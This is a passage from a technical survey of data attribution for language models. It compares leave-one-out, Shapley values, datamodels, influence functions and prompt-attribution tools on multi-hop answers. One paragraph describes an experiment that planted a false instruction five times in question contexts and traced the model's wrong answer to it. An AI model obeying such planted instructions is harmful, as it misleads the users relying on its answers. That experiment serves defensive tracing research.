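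The interaction depends on which pair is tested, because two copies of the same premise can substitute for each other. Their interaction is −1 whenever T contains no further copy of that premise but at least one copy of the other premise, and the index is −(1/9 − 1/19), or about −0.058. An experimenter who tested two documents about Bo's birthplace would see a negative interaction and might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

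| Measurement | Two premises, ten copies each | Conclusion stated in twenty documents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each document | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each document | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Loss from deleting all copies of one premise, or any ten statements | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction between documents from groups A and B, or any two statements | +1/19 | −1/19 |
| Interaction between two copies of one premise | −0.058 | does not apply |

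The size of these numbers means little by itself. Tsai and colleagues show that the conditions behind the Shapley value no longer determine a single formula once pairs also receive scores. The Banzhaf interaction index, which gives every set T the same weight, would put the interactions at plus and minus 1/262,144, though the signs are the same under both formulas in this example. The pair scores of the Shapley interaction index also don't add up to anything useful, since the individual Shapley values already account for the whole gain.

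*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to see why the Shapley value is equal for such different functions. A document's average contribution can be plotted against t, the probability of including each other document. The leave-one-out effect is the height of this curve at t = 1, and the Shapley value is the area under it. For a document that states the conclusion, the curve is (1−t)¹⁹. It starts at 1, because the document is enough when all the others are missing. For a copy of a premise, the curve is (1−t)⁹[1−(1−t)¹⁰]. It starts at 0, rises to about 0.27 when each other document has a 7 per cent chance of inclusion, and then falls. Both curves end at 0 and have an area of 1/20. They differ most when nearly all the related documents are missing, a case that a leave-one-out test doesn't measure.

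### When one premise is rare

One fact may appear in more documents than another. Suppose that only one document names Bo as Ana's closest friend, while nineteen give Bo's birthplace. Removing the document about the friendship stops the model from answering correctly, while removing any other single document has no effect. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 1 for that document and 0 for the rest, the same as for a memorised answer with a single source.

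Shapley values don't help much, because the rare document gets 19/20 of the credit and each of the others gets 1/380, so the effective number of sources is only 1.4. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small classification example with clusters of different sizes. The point that is alone in its cluster is the only one with a leave-one-out value above zero, and it also has the highest Shapley value.

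In web text, some of the facts behind an answer probably often appear on many more pages than others. For example, far more pages give a famous person's birthplace than name that person's obscure friend. An attribution profile with one dominant document may therefore show only which fact was rarer.

### Datamodels

Nobody can train a model on every subset of even a few dozen documents. A datamodel is a formula that predicts v(S) for untried subsets. The experimenter trains models on a sample of random subsets, records how each model performs, and fits the formula to the results.

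A linear datamodel predicts a model's output by giving each document a fixed weight and adding up the weights of those in the training subset. *Datamodels* (2022) found that this works well for image classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The predictions matched the real outputs almost perfectly once the outputs were averaged over 100 models trained on the same subset. Interactions are therefore not always important. Many similar photographs may each contribute a little to a classification, and such contributions could be close to additive.

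Premises are a harder case. Over the four possible subsets, the best linear fit is −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2 for z₁z₂ and 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2 for z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. The documents have the same weights in both fits and only the constant differs, so a reader who looked only at the documents' scores would again be unable to tell premises from copies.

Heidari and colleagues prove how far such functions are from linear. Any v(S) can be written as a weighted sum of products of the z's, and its interaction degree is the number of documents in the largest product. Suppose each required fact is in exactly one document, and the model answers a question correctly if and only if it trained on all of them. If the question requires k facts, v is the product z₁z₂…z_k, which has degree k and cannot be rewritten with smaller products. When v is an average over many questions, its degree is the largest number of facts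 that any of them requires, because every product has a positive weight and so none can cancel. A linear datamodel has degree at most 1, and even a datamodel that includes all pairs can't represent a three-hop question exactly.

The converse of the theorem is false. The function for two copies, z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, also has degree 2, although it involves no inference. Heidari and colleagues show that with several copies of each fact, the degree equals the total number of copies. It is therefore 20 both for the answer inferred from two premises and for the answer stated twenty times. A high degree shows that the documents' effects are not additive, but not whether the documents are needed together or can substitute for each other.

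Functions of high degree can still have a simple structure, which makes it possible to learn them from few examples. Written out in full, a function of 24 groups of documents may need 2²⁴, or about 17 million, coefficients. But if we go through the groups in order, with all copies of a premise next to each other, we need to track only whether an earlier premise is missing altogether and whether a copy of the current one has turned up. A tensor train is a formula that works this way. It has two small matrices for each group, one for when the group is included and one for when it isn't, and multiplies the matrices that apply in order. With two-by-two matrices, 24 groups need only 184 numbers.

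Heidari and colleagues tested this on an artificial arithmetic task. The network starts from a number between 0 and 30 and applies three relations, each of which adds a fixed amount and wraps around after 30. For example, it might go from 2 to 6, then to 13, then to 16. The training data had 24 removable groups of examples. Two of the three relations in each chain depended on these groups, with three interchangeable groups for each, and the third relation was always available. For every subset, they trained an eight-layer network from scratch and measured the log-probability it gave to the correct final number. The network wrote out its intermediate numbers, so this was not latent reasoning, but it still had to combine relations it had learned separately.

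They fitted the datamodels to at most 1,024 subsets, about 0.006 per cent of all possible ones, and tested them on 256 others. In the table, a prediction error of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The last two columns give the datamodel's typical error, in log-probability, in predicting the effect of removing either all the groups that teach one relation or just one group.

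| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Error, whole relation removed | Error, one group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 | 1.184 |
| All pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 | 0.962 |
| All pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 | 1.326 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 | 0.559 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the linear model, which suggests that its form was the problem and not a shortage of data. The tensor train's error was 89 per cent lower. It also predicted joint removal best, though its error of 1.395 in log-probability still corresponds to a factor of about four in probability. A baseline that used only the number of groups in the training set matched the tensor train when a single group was removed, with an error of 0.556. That makes sense, because two other groups still supplied the same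 examples, and it didn't matter which group was missing.

The task suits the method unusually well. Its inventors built it with strong interactions, and because they knew which groups taught which relation, they could offer the tensor train an order that kept those groups together. (It could also use a shuffled order, and the fitting procedure chose between them.)

Heidari and colleagues used a version with twelve groups to test whether datamodels can identify which documents belong together. Each chain needed three relations, with two groups for each relation, so eight of the 220 possible triples were complete. They ranked the triples by predicted interaction and scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if all the complete triples come first. After 160 new subsets, the tensor train scored 0.762 and the datamodel with all pairs and triples scored 0.318. With 48 or 64 new subsets,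 the simpler datamodel was slightly better.

Individual Shapley values identified the same triples poorly. When the researchers picked the three groups with the highest values, the best datamodel found a complete set for 12 of 20 chains (60 per cent). Someone who knew which six groups mattered and picked three of them at random would succeed 40 per cent of the time. The Shapley values were therefore useful largely for identifying the relevant groups, and they added little information about how to combine them.

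The gain was smaller on a real language model. Heidari and colleagues adapted an existing task, Sport–Music, built around five pairings of a sport with a kind of music. Each pairing had one removable group of sport documents and one of music documents. After 96 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2-7B, a linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variation in unseen results, and a model made of five products, a relative of the tensor train, explained 67 per cent. The product model thus removed about a fifth of the linear model's unexplained variation, compared with nine tenths in the arithmetic task. Averaging several product models raised the variation explained to 73 per cent. These figures come from different splits of the same 96 runs, and the single product model's score varied by about 8 percentage points between splits. On ordinary news classification, simpler datamodels gave more accurate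 attributions overall.

### Interactions without retraining

The usual way to score a group of documents with influence functions is to add up their individual scores, but a sum cannot capture interactions between documents. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranking documents by individual scores also over-counts near-duplicates.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair. An ordinary influence function assumes that the loss on the answer changes in proportion to the shift in the parameters. But a loss surface is curved, and a double shift in one direction can raise the loss by more than twice as much. If uᵢ is document i's gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the answer, the estimated effect of removing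 a group S from N documents is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^{\top}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

The first sum is the usual score. The second compares the documents' shifts in pairs and is typically positive when two documents shift the model in similar directions. Removing both then raises the loss by more than their separate scores suggest, as expected for two copies of a fact. Because f is a loss, the sign is the reverse of the one used for v, so a positive term means that the documents can replace each other and a negative term means that they are needed together.

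Heo and colleagues compared the estimate with retraining on six small combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to an image network. They removed groups of up to 400 similar examples and checked whether the estimated effects were in the right order. Adding the new term gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, raising it by up to 0.67. Because groups of similar examples are highly redundant, this is strong evidence that the term captures redundancy.

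They also used the method to choose 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting models averaged 66.85 over seven tasks and beat all the other selection methods on five. Selecting by ordinary summed influence gave an average of 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from random selection, probably because the highest-scoring examples were too similar. The pairwise term added only about 50 seconds per task to the many hours needed to compute the gradients.

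None of these tests involved a multi-hop question, and there are reasons to doubt that the method would identify premises as well as it identifies copies. It still adds up the parameter shifts, so it misses how learning one premise changes the way the network stores the other. In the small-model experiments, Heo and colleagues also treated H_f as block-diagonal, which ignores curvature between blocks of parameters. If the blocks are layers, as in their approximation of the training Hessian, the method estimates no interaction between facts stored in different layers. Yet to answer a two-hop question, a network often needs the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones.

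Repetition also makes the interaction between facts hard to detect, because the estimate describes small changes around the fully trained model. In the example with ten copies of each premise, removing any two documents from the full set changes nothing, so even an exact pairwise measurement would give 0. Real models respond more gradually than this all-or-nothing example, but the interaction is still likely to be faint while many other copies remain.

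### The cost of measuring interactions

Exact Shapley values for twenty documents require 2²⁰ training runs, or about a million. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number by sampling random orders of the documents and stopping each one when the score is close to that of the full dataset. Datamodels also need only a sample of subsets, but *Datamodels* used up to 300,000 trained classifiers. That many runs are feasible for small networks. A few dozen or a hundred runs are feasible for fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a large language model.

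Pairwise influence scores need no retraining, but the five million sequences that Grosse and colleagues scanned would form more than twelve trillion pairs. A search would have to begin with a short list, and choosing that list by individual scores is risky because a premise that is repeated many times may score close to zero.

Joint removal requires the experimenter to know which documents contain the same fact. If someone finds all twenty documents about Ana and Bo and deletes ten at random, the chance of removing all ten copies of either premise is about 1 in 92,000. Otherwise at least one copy of each premise survives, and the inferred answer looks as robust as a memorised one. The same happens if a search finds nine copies of a premise and misses the tenth. Once someone has sorted the documents by the facts they contain, reading them will often show whether any of them states the conclusion.

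Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem because the experimenter wrote the documents and knows the groups. The interaction between two premises can be estimated from four fine-tuning runs that include both premises, only the first, only the second, and neither, although random differences between runs affect the estimate. But in the experiment with Nadia and Scala, the model had learned one of the two premises in pretraining, so a full measurement would require pretraining a model without it.

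### Positive interactions without inference

Even a well-measured positive interaction doesn't prove that the model inferred the answer, because one document can help the model learn from another. Suppose the only document that states where Ana's closest friend was born is in Spanish, and a second document teaches the model the Spanish needed to understand the first. The model answers "Lima" only if it has trained on both, so v = z₁z₂ and the interaction is +1. But the model has memorised the answer, because the Spanish document states it.

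Heidari and colleagues found a similar positive interaction in a different arithmetic experiment. They grouped the training problems by length, split each group randomly into two halves, and trained a network on every combination of the eight halves. The two halves of the longest problems had a positive interaction around the time the network learned to solve those problems, but by the end of training the interaction had fallen to about −0.20. Both halves contained the same kind of problem, so neither supplied a premise that the other lacked. More examples probably helped the network learn the method sooner, and after that either half could largely replace the other. The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on when training stops.

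Contrast between examples can have a similar effect. Heo and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that two similar examples with different labels help more together than you would expect from their separate effects, because the pair shows where the boundary between the classes lies.

Whether two documents appear to interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.1 with neither document, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction in probability is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = +0.4. In log-probability it is exactly 0, because each document triples the probability whether or not the other is present. Influence functions usually work with log-probabilities, so they can show no interaction where a test based on accuracy shows a clear one.

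An experimenter can check for some of these alternatives by substitution. In the Spanish example, the model should still give the same answer if the experimenter replaces the language lesson with one that teaches the same words through unrelated sentences. If the model inferred the answer from "Bo was born in Lima", it should no longer give that answer when the experimenter replaces that sentence with one about somebody else's birthplace.

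## What does attribution show when the premises are in the prompt?

Removing a passage from the prompt requires no retraining, so an experimenter can measure v(S) directly by deleting every passage outside S, running the same model and recording the probability of the original answer. Random variation between training runs therefore doesn't affect the measurement. With two premises, four runs of the model are enough to calculate the leave-one-out effects, the Shapley values and the interaction.

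*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents fetched for the same query tend to overlap in content. A practical method therefore has to use far fewer runs than the exact calculation and handle both premises and repeated content.

### What each method reports

Suppose again that a prompt contains "Ana's closest friend is Bo" and "Bo was born in Lima". The model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.90 when both premises are present and 0.05 when one or both are missing. In a second prompt, two passages each state that Ana's closest friend was born in Lima, and either passage alone is enough for the model to give "Lima" a probability of 0.90.

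Leave-one-out scores each premise 0.85 and each copy 0. It requires running the model once per passage, which is slow for long prompts. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds it up with approximations, such as replacing the original model with a smaller one, but finds that smaller models give less faithful scores. The scores could be even less faithful for inferred answers, because a small model may fail to combine the premises.

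Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite test in *TracLLM*, which keeps one passage and removes all the others. "Lima" stays at 0.05 when only a premise is kept and rises to 0.90 when only a copy is kept. They point out that this test misses answers that need several texts, and that leave-one-out misses texts that are duplicated.

Together, the two tests distinguish premises from copies. With two sources, the interaction equals a passage's leave-one-out effect minus the gain from that passage alone, which is 0.85 − 0 = +0.85 for the premises and 0 − 0.85 = −0.85 for the copies. The single-passage test still works when the prompt has ten copies of each premise and every leave-one-out effect is 0, because one premise alone can't produce "Lima". It can fail when one premise is enough for the model to guess the answer. If "Bo was born in Lima" is the only sentence in the prompt that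 mentions a city, the model may answer "Lima" without the premise that identifies Bo.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear datamodel to the prompt. The method repeatedly keeps or drops each sentence at random and records the probability p of the original answer. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method converts each p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because a linear formula could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. It then fits one weight per sentence with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and reports the weights as scores.

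For the Lima prompts, the log-odds are 2.20 at a probability of 0.90 and −2.94 at 0.05, a gap of 5.14. As in the linear fits to training subsets, premises and copies get the same weight, here half the gap, or 2.57, without the LASSO penalty. The log-odds of individual runs still differ between the two prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an answer about Antarctic weather that depended on two sentences. Its log-odds formed four clusters, one for each combination of sentences included or left out, because the two effects were nearly additive. Two premises would produce only two clusters, and the high one would contain only the runs with both sentences. With two copies, the low cluster would contain only the runs with neither.

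Heavy duplication weakens the scores further. If five passages state the answer, a random removal leaves at least one in the prompt 31 times out of 32, and each passage's weight drops to a sixteenth of the gap.

TracLLM searches long prompts by elimination. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group with a method such as Shapley, keeps the K best groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage. When it averages a group's contributions over different random orders, it includes only the largest, for example the top fifth. Wang and colleagues justify this with the premises "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Whichever premise comes first adds little to the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie, which lowers an ordinary average. In the Lima example, averaging only the largest contributions raises each premise's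 score from 0.425 to 0.85, but it does the same for each copy, because a copy contributes 0.85 whenever it comes first.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in idealised cases, TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if K is large enough. The proof covers both answers that need all of these passages and answers for which any one is enough, so readers can't tell from the list which kind of answer it was.

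*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes a way to divide payments among the websites behind a search engine's answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the score of its best source, which makes exact Shapley values quick to calculate. If two copies of a source fully support a point, each gets half the credit.

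MaxShapley never reruns the answering model, so it measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it. Its formula also can't represent premises that must be combined to support the answer. Suppose the only key point is that Ana's closest friend was born in Lima, and each premise gets a support score of 0.5. The pair is also worth 0.5, because only the best source counts, so each premise gets 0.25. If the answer states both facts, each premise can support its own key point and get half the credit, but the interaction between them is zero.

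| Method | Each of two premises | Each of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Lima" with this passage alone | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.85 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| ContextCite, without the LASSO penalty (log-odds) | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| TracLLM, average of the largest contributions | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MaxShapley, one key point | 0.25, if each has support 0.5 | 0.50 |

Other methods measure interactions directly. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a Fourier transform, which rewrites v as a sum of products of signs. Let sᵢ be −1 if passage i is in the prompt and +1 if it isn't. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then

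$$v_{\text{premises}} = \tfrac14(1 - s_1 - s_2 + s_1s_2), \qquad v_{\text{copies}} = \tfrac14(3 - s_1 - s_2 - s_1s_2)$$

Each passage has the same coefficient in both formulas, but the pair's coefficient is positive for premises and negative for copies. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and it chooses which inputs to remove so that it can find those coefficients even with roughly a thousand inputs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the interactions it found in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the sentences human annotators marked as necessary.

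SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025). ProxySPEX needs fewer because it first fits decision trees to the model's outputs. The inputs it selects influence the output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by methods that ignore interactions.

### Results on multi-hop questions

HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a similar set built by chaining single-fact questions, come with labels for the passages or sentences that a reader needs to answer each question. Researchers often judge an attribution method by whether it finds the labelled ones.

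Patel and colleagues relabelled 100 MuSiQue questions by hand, with six candidate sources each, because the original labels can be unreliable. They compared MaxShapley's top sources with the relevant ones using the Jaccard index, the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either, and the average was 0.88. When a question has two relevant sources and only one is in the method's top two, the index is 1/3. If every question had two relevant sources and the method always found at least one, an average of 0.88 would mean that it found both about 82 per cent of the time. MaxShapley used 5.4 per cent of the tokens that exact Shapley values required.

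*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) attributes answers with a single attention head, a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones. The method credits the text that this head attends to most as the model writes each word of the answer. On HotpotQA, the method's F1 score fell unevenly as chains got longer. F1 combines the share of credited text that is right with the share of the right text that gets credit.

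| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The groups differ in size, especially above two hops, so the small differences between them mean little. Basu and colleagues also selected the head on single-fact questions, where it attends to the words of the answer in the prompt. Such a head is well suited to finding the last fact in a chain, but there is no obvious reason it would find the earlier ones. They suggest selecting heads on multi-hop questions instead.

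Wang and colleagues also report results on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, but these concern copies, not premises. They planted a false instruction five times in each MuSiQue context and tried to trace the model's wrong answer back to it. TracLLM reached a precision of 0.94 and leave-one-out only 0.17, as expected when any one copy is enough to produce the wrong answer. The single-passage test also reached 0.94, in about 4 seconds per question instead of about 400.

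Human labels of supporting evidence are an unreliable guide to what a model uses. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on questions they had answered correctly, removing the evidence for one labelled step at a time. On average, the models then failed to answer correctly in only 27.4 per cent of cases on MuSiQue and 16.6 per cent on HotpotQA. Removing the same amount of unrelated text barely changed accuracy. When evidence was missing, the models could sometimes recall the answer, find the missing fact in an unlabelled passage, or guess from a surface cue.

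A faithful attribution method may therefore disagree with the labels. If a model can give Bo's birthplace without the passage that states it, that passage should get little credit, even though an annotator marked it as necessary. It may still get some, because it can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway. A low F1 score can result from a shortcut in the model or an error in the method.

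Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to remove these shortcuts. They gave the entities invented names and added complete false trails. For example, a man's son wrote a manuscript held in one museum, and his nephew wrote another held in a different museum, so a model can't just pick the only museum mentioned. Removing one step now prevented a correct answer in 94.4 per cent of cases. With all the evidence present, the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and about two thirds of their wrong answers were the endpoints of false trails. These questions are much better for testing attribution because the labelled premises are nearly always the ones the model needs.

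### The evidence at the final choice

Even when both premises matter, they can act at different points in the computation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two-step MuSiQue questions. Each question had a bridge passage, like the one that names Bo as Ana's friend, and a passage with the final fact, like the one about Bo's birthplace. The first test removed each passage and measured how far the right answer's log-probability lead over an alternative fell. The second test left the text in place but weakened the information that attention carries directly from each passage to the point where the model produces the answer. The table gives the fall in the lead for each test. For the second test, the fall is relative to weakening unrelated passages.

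| Model | Bridge passage removed | Final-fact passage removed | Bridge passage weakened at the choice | Final-fact passage weakened at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.98 | 5.82 | 0.09 | 4.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.27 | 5.46 | 0.14 | 3.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.07 | 4.50 | 0.43 | 3.42 |

The bridge passage contributes to the answer but has almost no direct effect at the final choice. For Qwen and Mistral, this direct effect is indistinguishable from zero. The passage probably acts earlier. For instance, the network could identify "Ana's closest friend" as Bo while processing the question, so that the final step only involves finding Bo's birthplace.

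If we divide the credit for the same answer between the two passages in proportion to these numbers, the bridge passage gets 19 to 25 per cent under the removal test and 2 to 11 per cent under the direct-influence test. A method that measures only attention during the final choice could make an inferred answer look as if the model had copied it from one passage.

The models also relied partly on memory or guessing. With the evidence removed, they still ranked the right answer above the alternative in 63 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 83 to 98 per cent when it was present. This may partly explain why removing the bridge passage had a fairly small effect.

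Written reasoning can concentrate the credit in a similar way. To score part of a response, ContextCite measures that part's probability given everything the model has already written. If the model has written "Ana's closest friend is Bo, who was born in", it can complete the sentence without the bridge passage. The bridge passage gets credit for "Bo", and only the birthplace passage gets credit for "Lima". To see both premises credited, an experimenter has to score the whole response.

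### One premise in the prompt, one in the weights

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests that models combine facts from the prompt more easily than facts from memory, partly because attention can reach both facts at once without looking anything up in the weights. In ImplicitHop, the Wikidata test by Detkov and colleagues, models combined two facts from the prompt every time but did worse on longer chains, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 99 per cent at three hops to 29 per cent at six. When the prompt instead listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, that language models tend to guess at random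 when the prompt contains distracting premises.

In another condition, Detkov and colleagues used real names in the prompt's facts, so the models could use both the prompt and memory. Accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71 per cent, compared with 4 to 29 per cent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 per cent from memory alone. The models seem to benefit from both, although real names may also allow shortcuts. The weights then act as a second copy of each fact, so removing a passage to test attribution may change the answer little.

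None of these conditions has one premise in the prompt and the other in the model's memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) comes closer. Its prompts change a fact, such as placing Paris in Italy, and its questions require the model to combine that change with facts it learned in training. Models do poorly at this, but the task also requires them to set aside the original fact. A premise about an invented person should be easier to use because it contradicts nothing in memory.

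Suppose the prompt contains "Ana's closest friend is Marie Curie" and nine irrelevant sentences, and the model answers that Ana's closest friend was born in Warsaw. The answer depends on two premises, so v = z₁z₂, where z₁ stands for the sentence about Ana and z₂ for Curie's birthplace. But the birthplace is in the weights, which are the same in every run, so z₂ is always 1 and v = z₁. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite therefore give all the credit to the sentence about Ana, and the effective number of sources is 1. A prompt that stated "Ana's closest friend was born in Warsaw" would produce the same profile, although the model could then copy the answer.

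When a model infers an answer from two premises, the spread of a prompt-only profile depends on how many of those premises are in the prompt. The effective number of sources is 2 if both are in the prompt and contribute equally, and 1 if only one is. If both premises are in the weights instead, no passage should get any credit.

Attention can be misleading here too. Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a dash, so that the model had to answer from memory. The head they use for attribution still attended strongly to the dash, so their method would have credited a passage that didn't contain the answer.

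One way to detect a missing premise is to compare what caused the answer with what supports it. Removing the sentence about Ana changes the answer, but the sentence doesn't mention Warsaw, so the model must have got the city from somewhere else. It might have used a fact from its weights, misread the prompt, or guessed. Replacing "Marie Curie" with "Albert Einstein" helps separate these explanations. If the answer changes from Warsaw to Ulm, and neither city appears in the prompt, the model has almost certainly combined the sentence about Ana with a birthplace it remembered.

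## Do reasoning answers draw on more training documents than factual answers?

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion. They also asked whether a typical answer draws on a handful of training sequences or on millions.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, reports that influence follows a power law, so a small share of the training sequences holds most of the influence, but each has little effect by itself. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and one more copy of a sequence with a score of 0.1 would make the model's answer only about 11 per cent more likely.

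Individual examples also hinted that factual and reasoning answers draw on training data differently, though they were not a systematic comparison. For simple factual questions, such as how economists measure inflation, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the answer, regardless of model size. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, one of the top sequences in the 52-billion-parameter model worked through a different problem, about averages. In the smallest model, a top sequence for the same problem was a legal text about the clips that hold up an elevator.

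### Comparing facts with reasoning

Ruis and colleagues compared factual and reasoning answers from two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters and were pretrained on the same data. They gave each model 40 factual questions, chosen so that it got half of them right, and 40 reasoning questions in simple mathematics. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The models wrote out their working.

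For each question, the researchers scored the same 5 million documents, a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens spread across pretraining. Including 20 control questions per model, they computed a billion scores.

They divided each score by the answer's information content, −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the answer. For example, a document that raises the log-probability of an answer containing 4.6 nats of information by 0.23 scores 0.05 per nat.

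A document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on the others. Ruis and colleagues measured this with the correlation between the documents' influence scores for two questions, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Two slope questions with different numbers but identically worded solutions had a correlation of 0.89. Pairs of factual questions averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. The researchers conclude that the documents contain procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to carry out a method rather than of one particular result.

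This pattern was strong for slope questions but weaker for linear equations. In the 35B model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions had a correlation above 0.30, the highest between a slope question and any other kind of question. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations exceeded the equivalent threshold. Ruis and colleagues therefore attribute most of the similarity between linear equations to superficial features, and note that the model was also less reliable at solving them.

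Documents at every rank also had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on most factual answers, and their influence varied less from one reasoning question to another. Both differences were larger in the 35B model. The researchers take this to mean that the models depend less on any individual document when they reason. For factual questions, whether the sample includes one of the most influential documents depends more on chance.

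Part of the difference could come from the length of the answers. Suppose one document adds 0.2 to the log-probability of a factual answer containing 2 nats of information, and another adds 0.2 to that of one step in a written solution containing 10 nats. The scores are 0.10 and 0.02 per nat, although both documents helped by the same amount. A model that assembled a solution from memorised steps could therefore produce low scores too. Comparing solutions with factual answers of equal length would help to separate these explanations.

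### Looking for the answers

A more direct way to detect memorised steps is to look for them in the influential documents. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent. They found the answer to 55 per cent of factual questions for the 7B model and 30 per cent for the 35B model. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and 0 per cent, even though they counted an answer as found when its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

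In a blog post, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues explain that these are percentages of the questions each model answered correctly. For the 20 factual questions each model got wrong, they found the answer only once. They also warn against comparing 55 per cent with 30 per cent, because the larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

The 7.4 per cent represents two arithmetic questions, and the model may not have memorised even these. A document containing one of the steps, 5 − 3 = 2, was among the ten most influential for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it probably mattered for some other reason.

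The reasoning steps could be missing from the top 500 documents only because the whole sample lacked them. The researchers could largely rule this out for arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 questions, they found at least one step in lower-ranked documents, such as one containing 5 + 4 = 9 at rank 2,140. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps in the whole sample. A keyword search will miss some steps, but the sample may have contained very little to copy, so the result for those two tasks is weak evidence against memorisation.

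Finding the answer among the top documents tells an auditor much more about whether the model reasoned than not finding it does. The search failed for 93 per cent of the 7B model's correct reasoning answers and 45 per cent of its correct factual answers, so a failed search only doubles the odds that the model reasoned. For the 35B model, the search failed for all the reasoning answers and 70 per cent of the factual ones, so a failed search raises the odds by a factor of 1.4.

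### Documents that show a method

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. For questions about calculating a slope, the researchers found 20 different documents that gave the method, seven as computer code and 13 as equations. One was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates and divides the differences. At least one of the 20 documents was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model.

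Code was also overrepresented in general. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the pretraining data would predict. But it was similarly overrepresented among the documents that did most to make the solutions less likely. The mix of sources also looked fairly similar for control questions that needed no reasoning.

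Even if a top-ranked document contains the right method, the model may not have learned the method from it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that shared vocabulary, the type of source and the way a text is organised can all lead to the same score. A page about slopes that contains the right formula could score highly because of the formula, or because of its words and their order. To find out which of these matters, an experimenter would have to change one of them in the training data and retrain the model.

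### Is the credit more widely spread?

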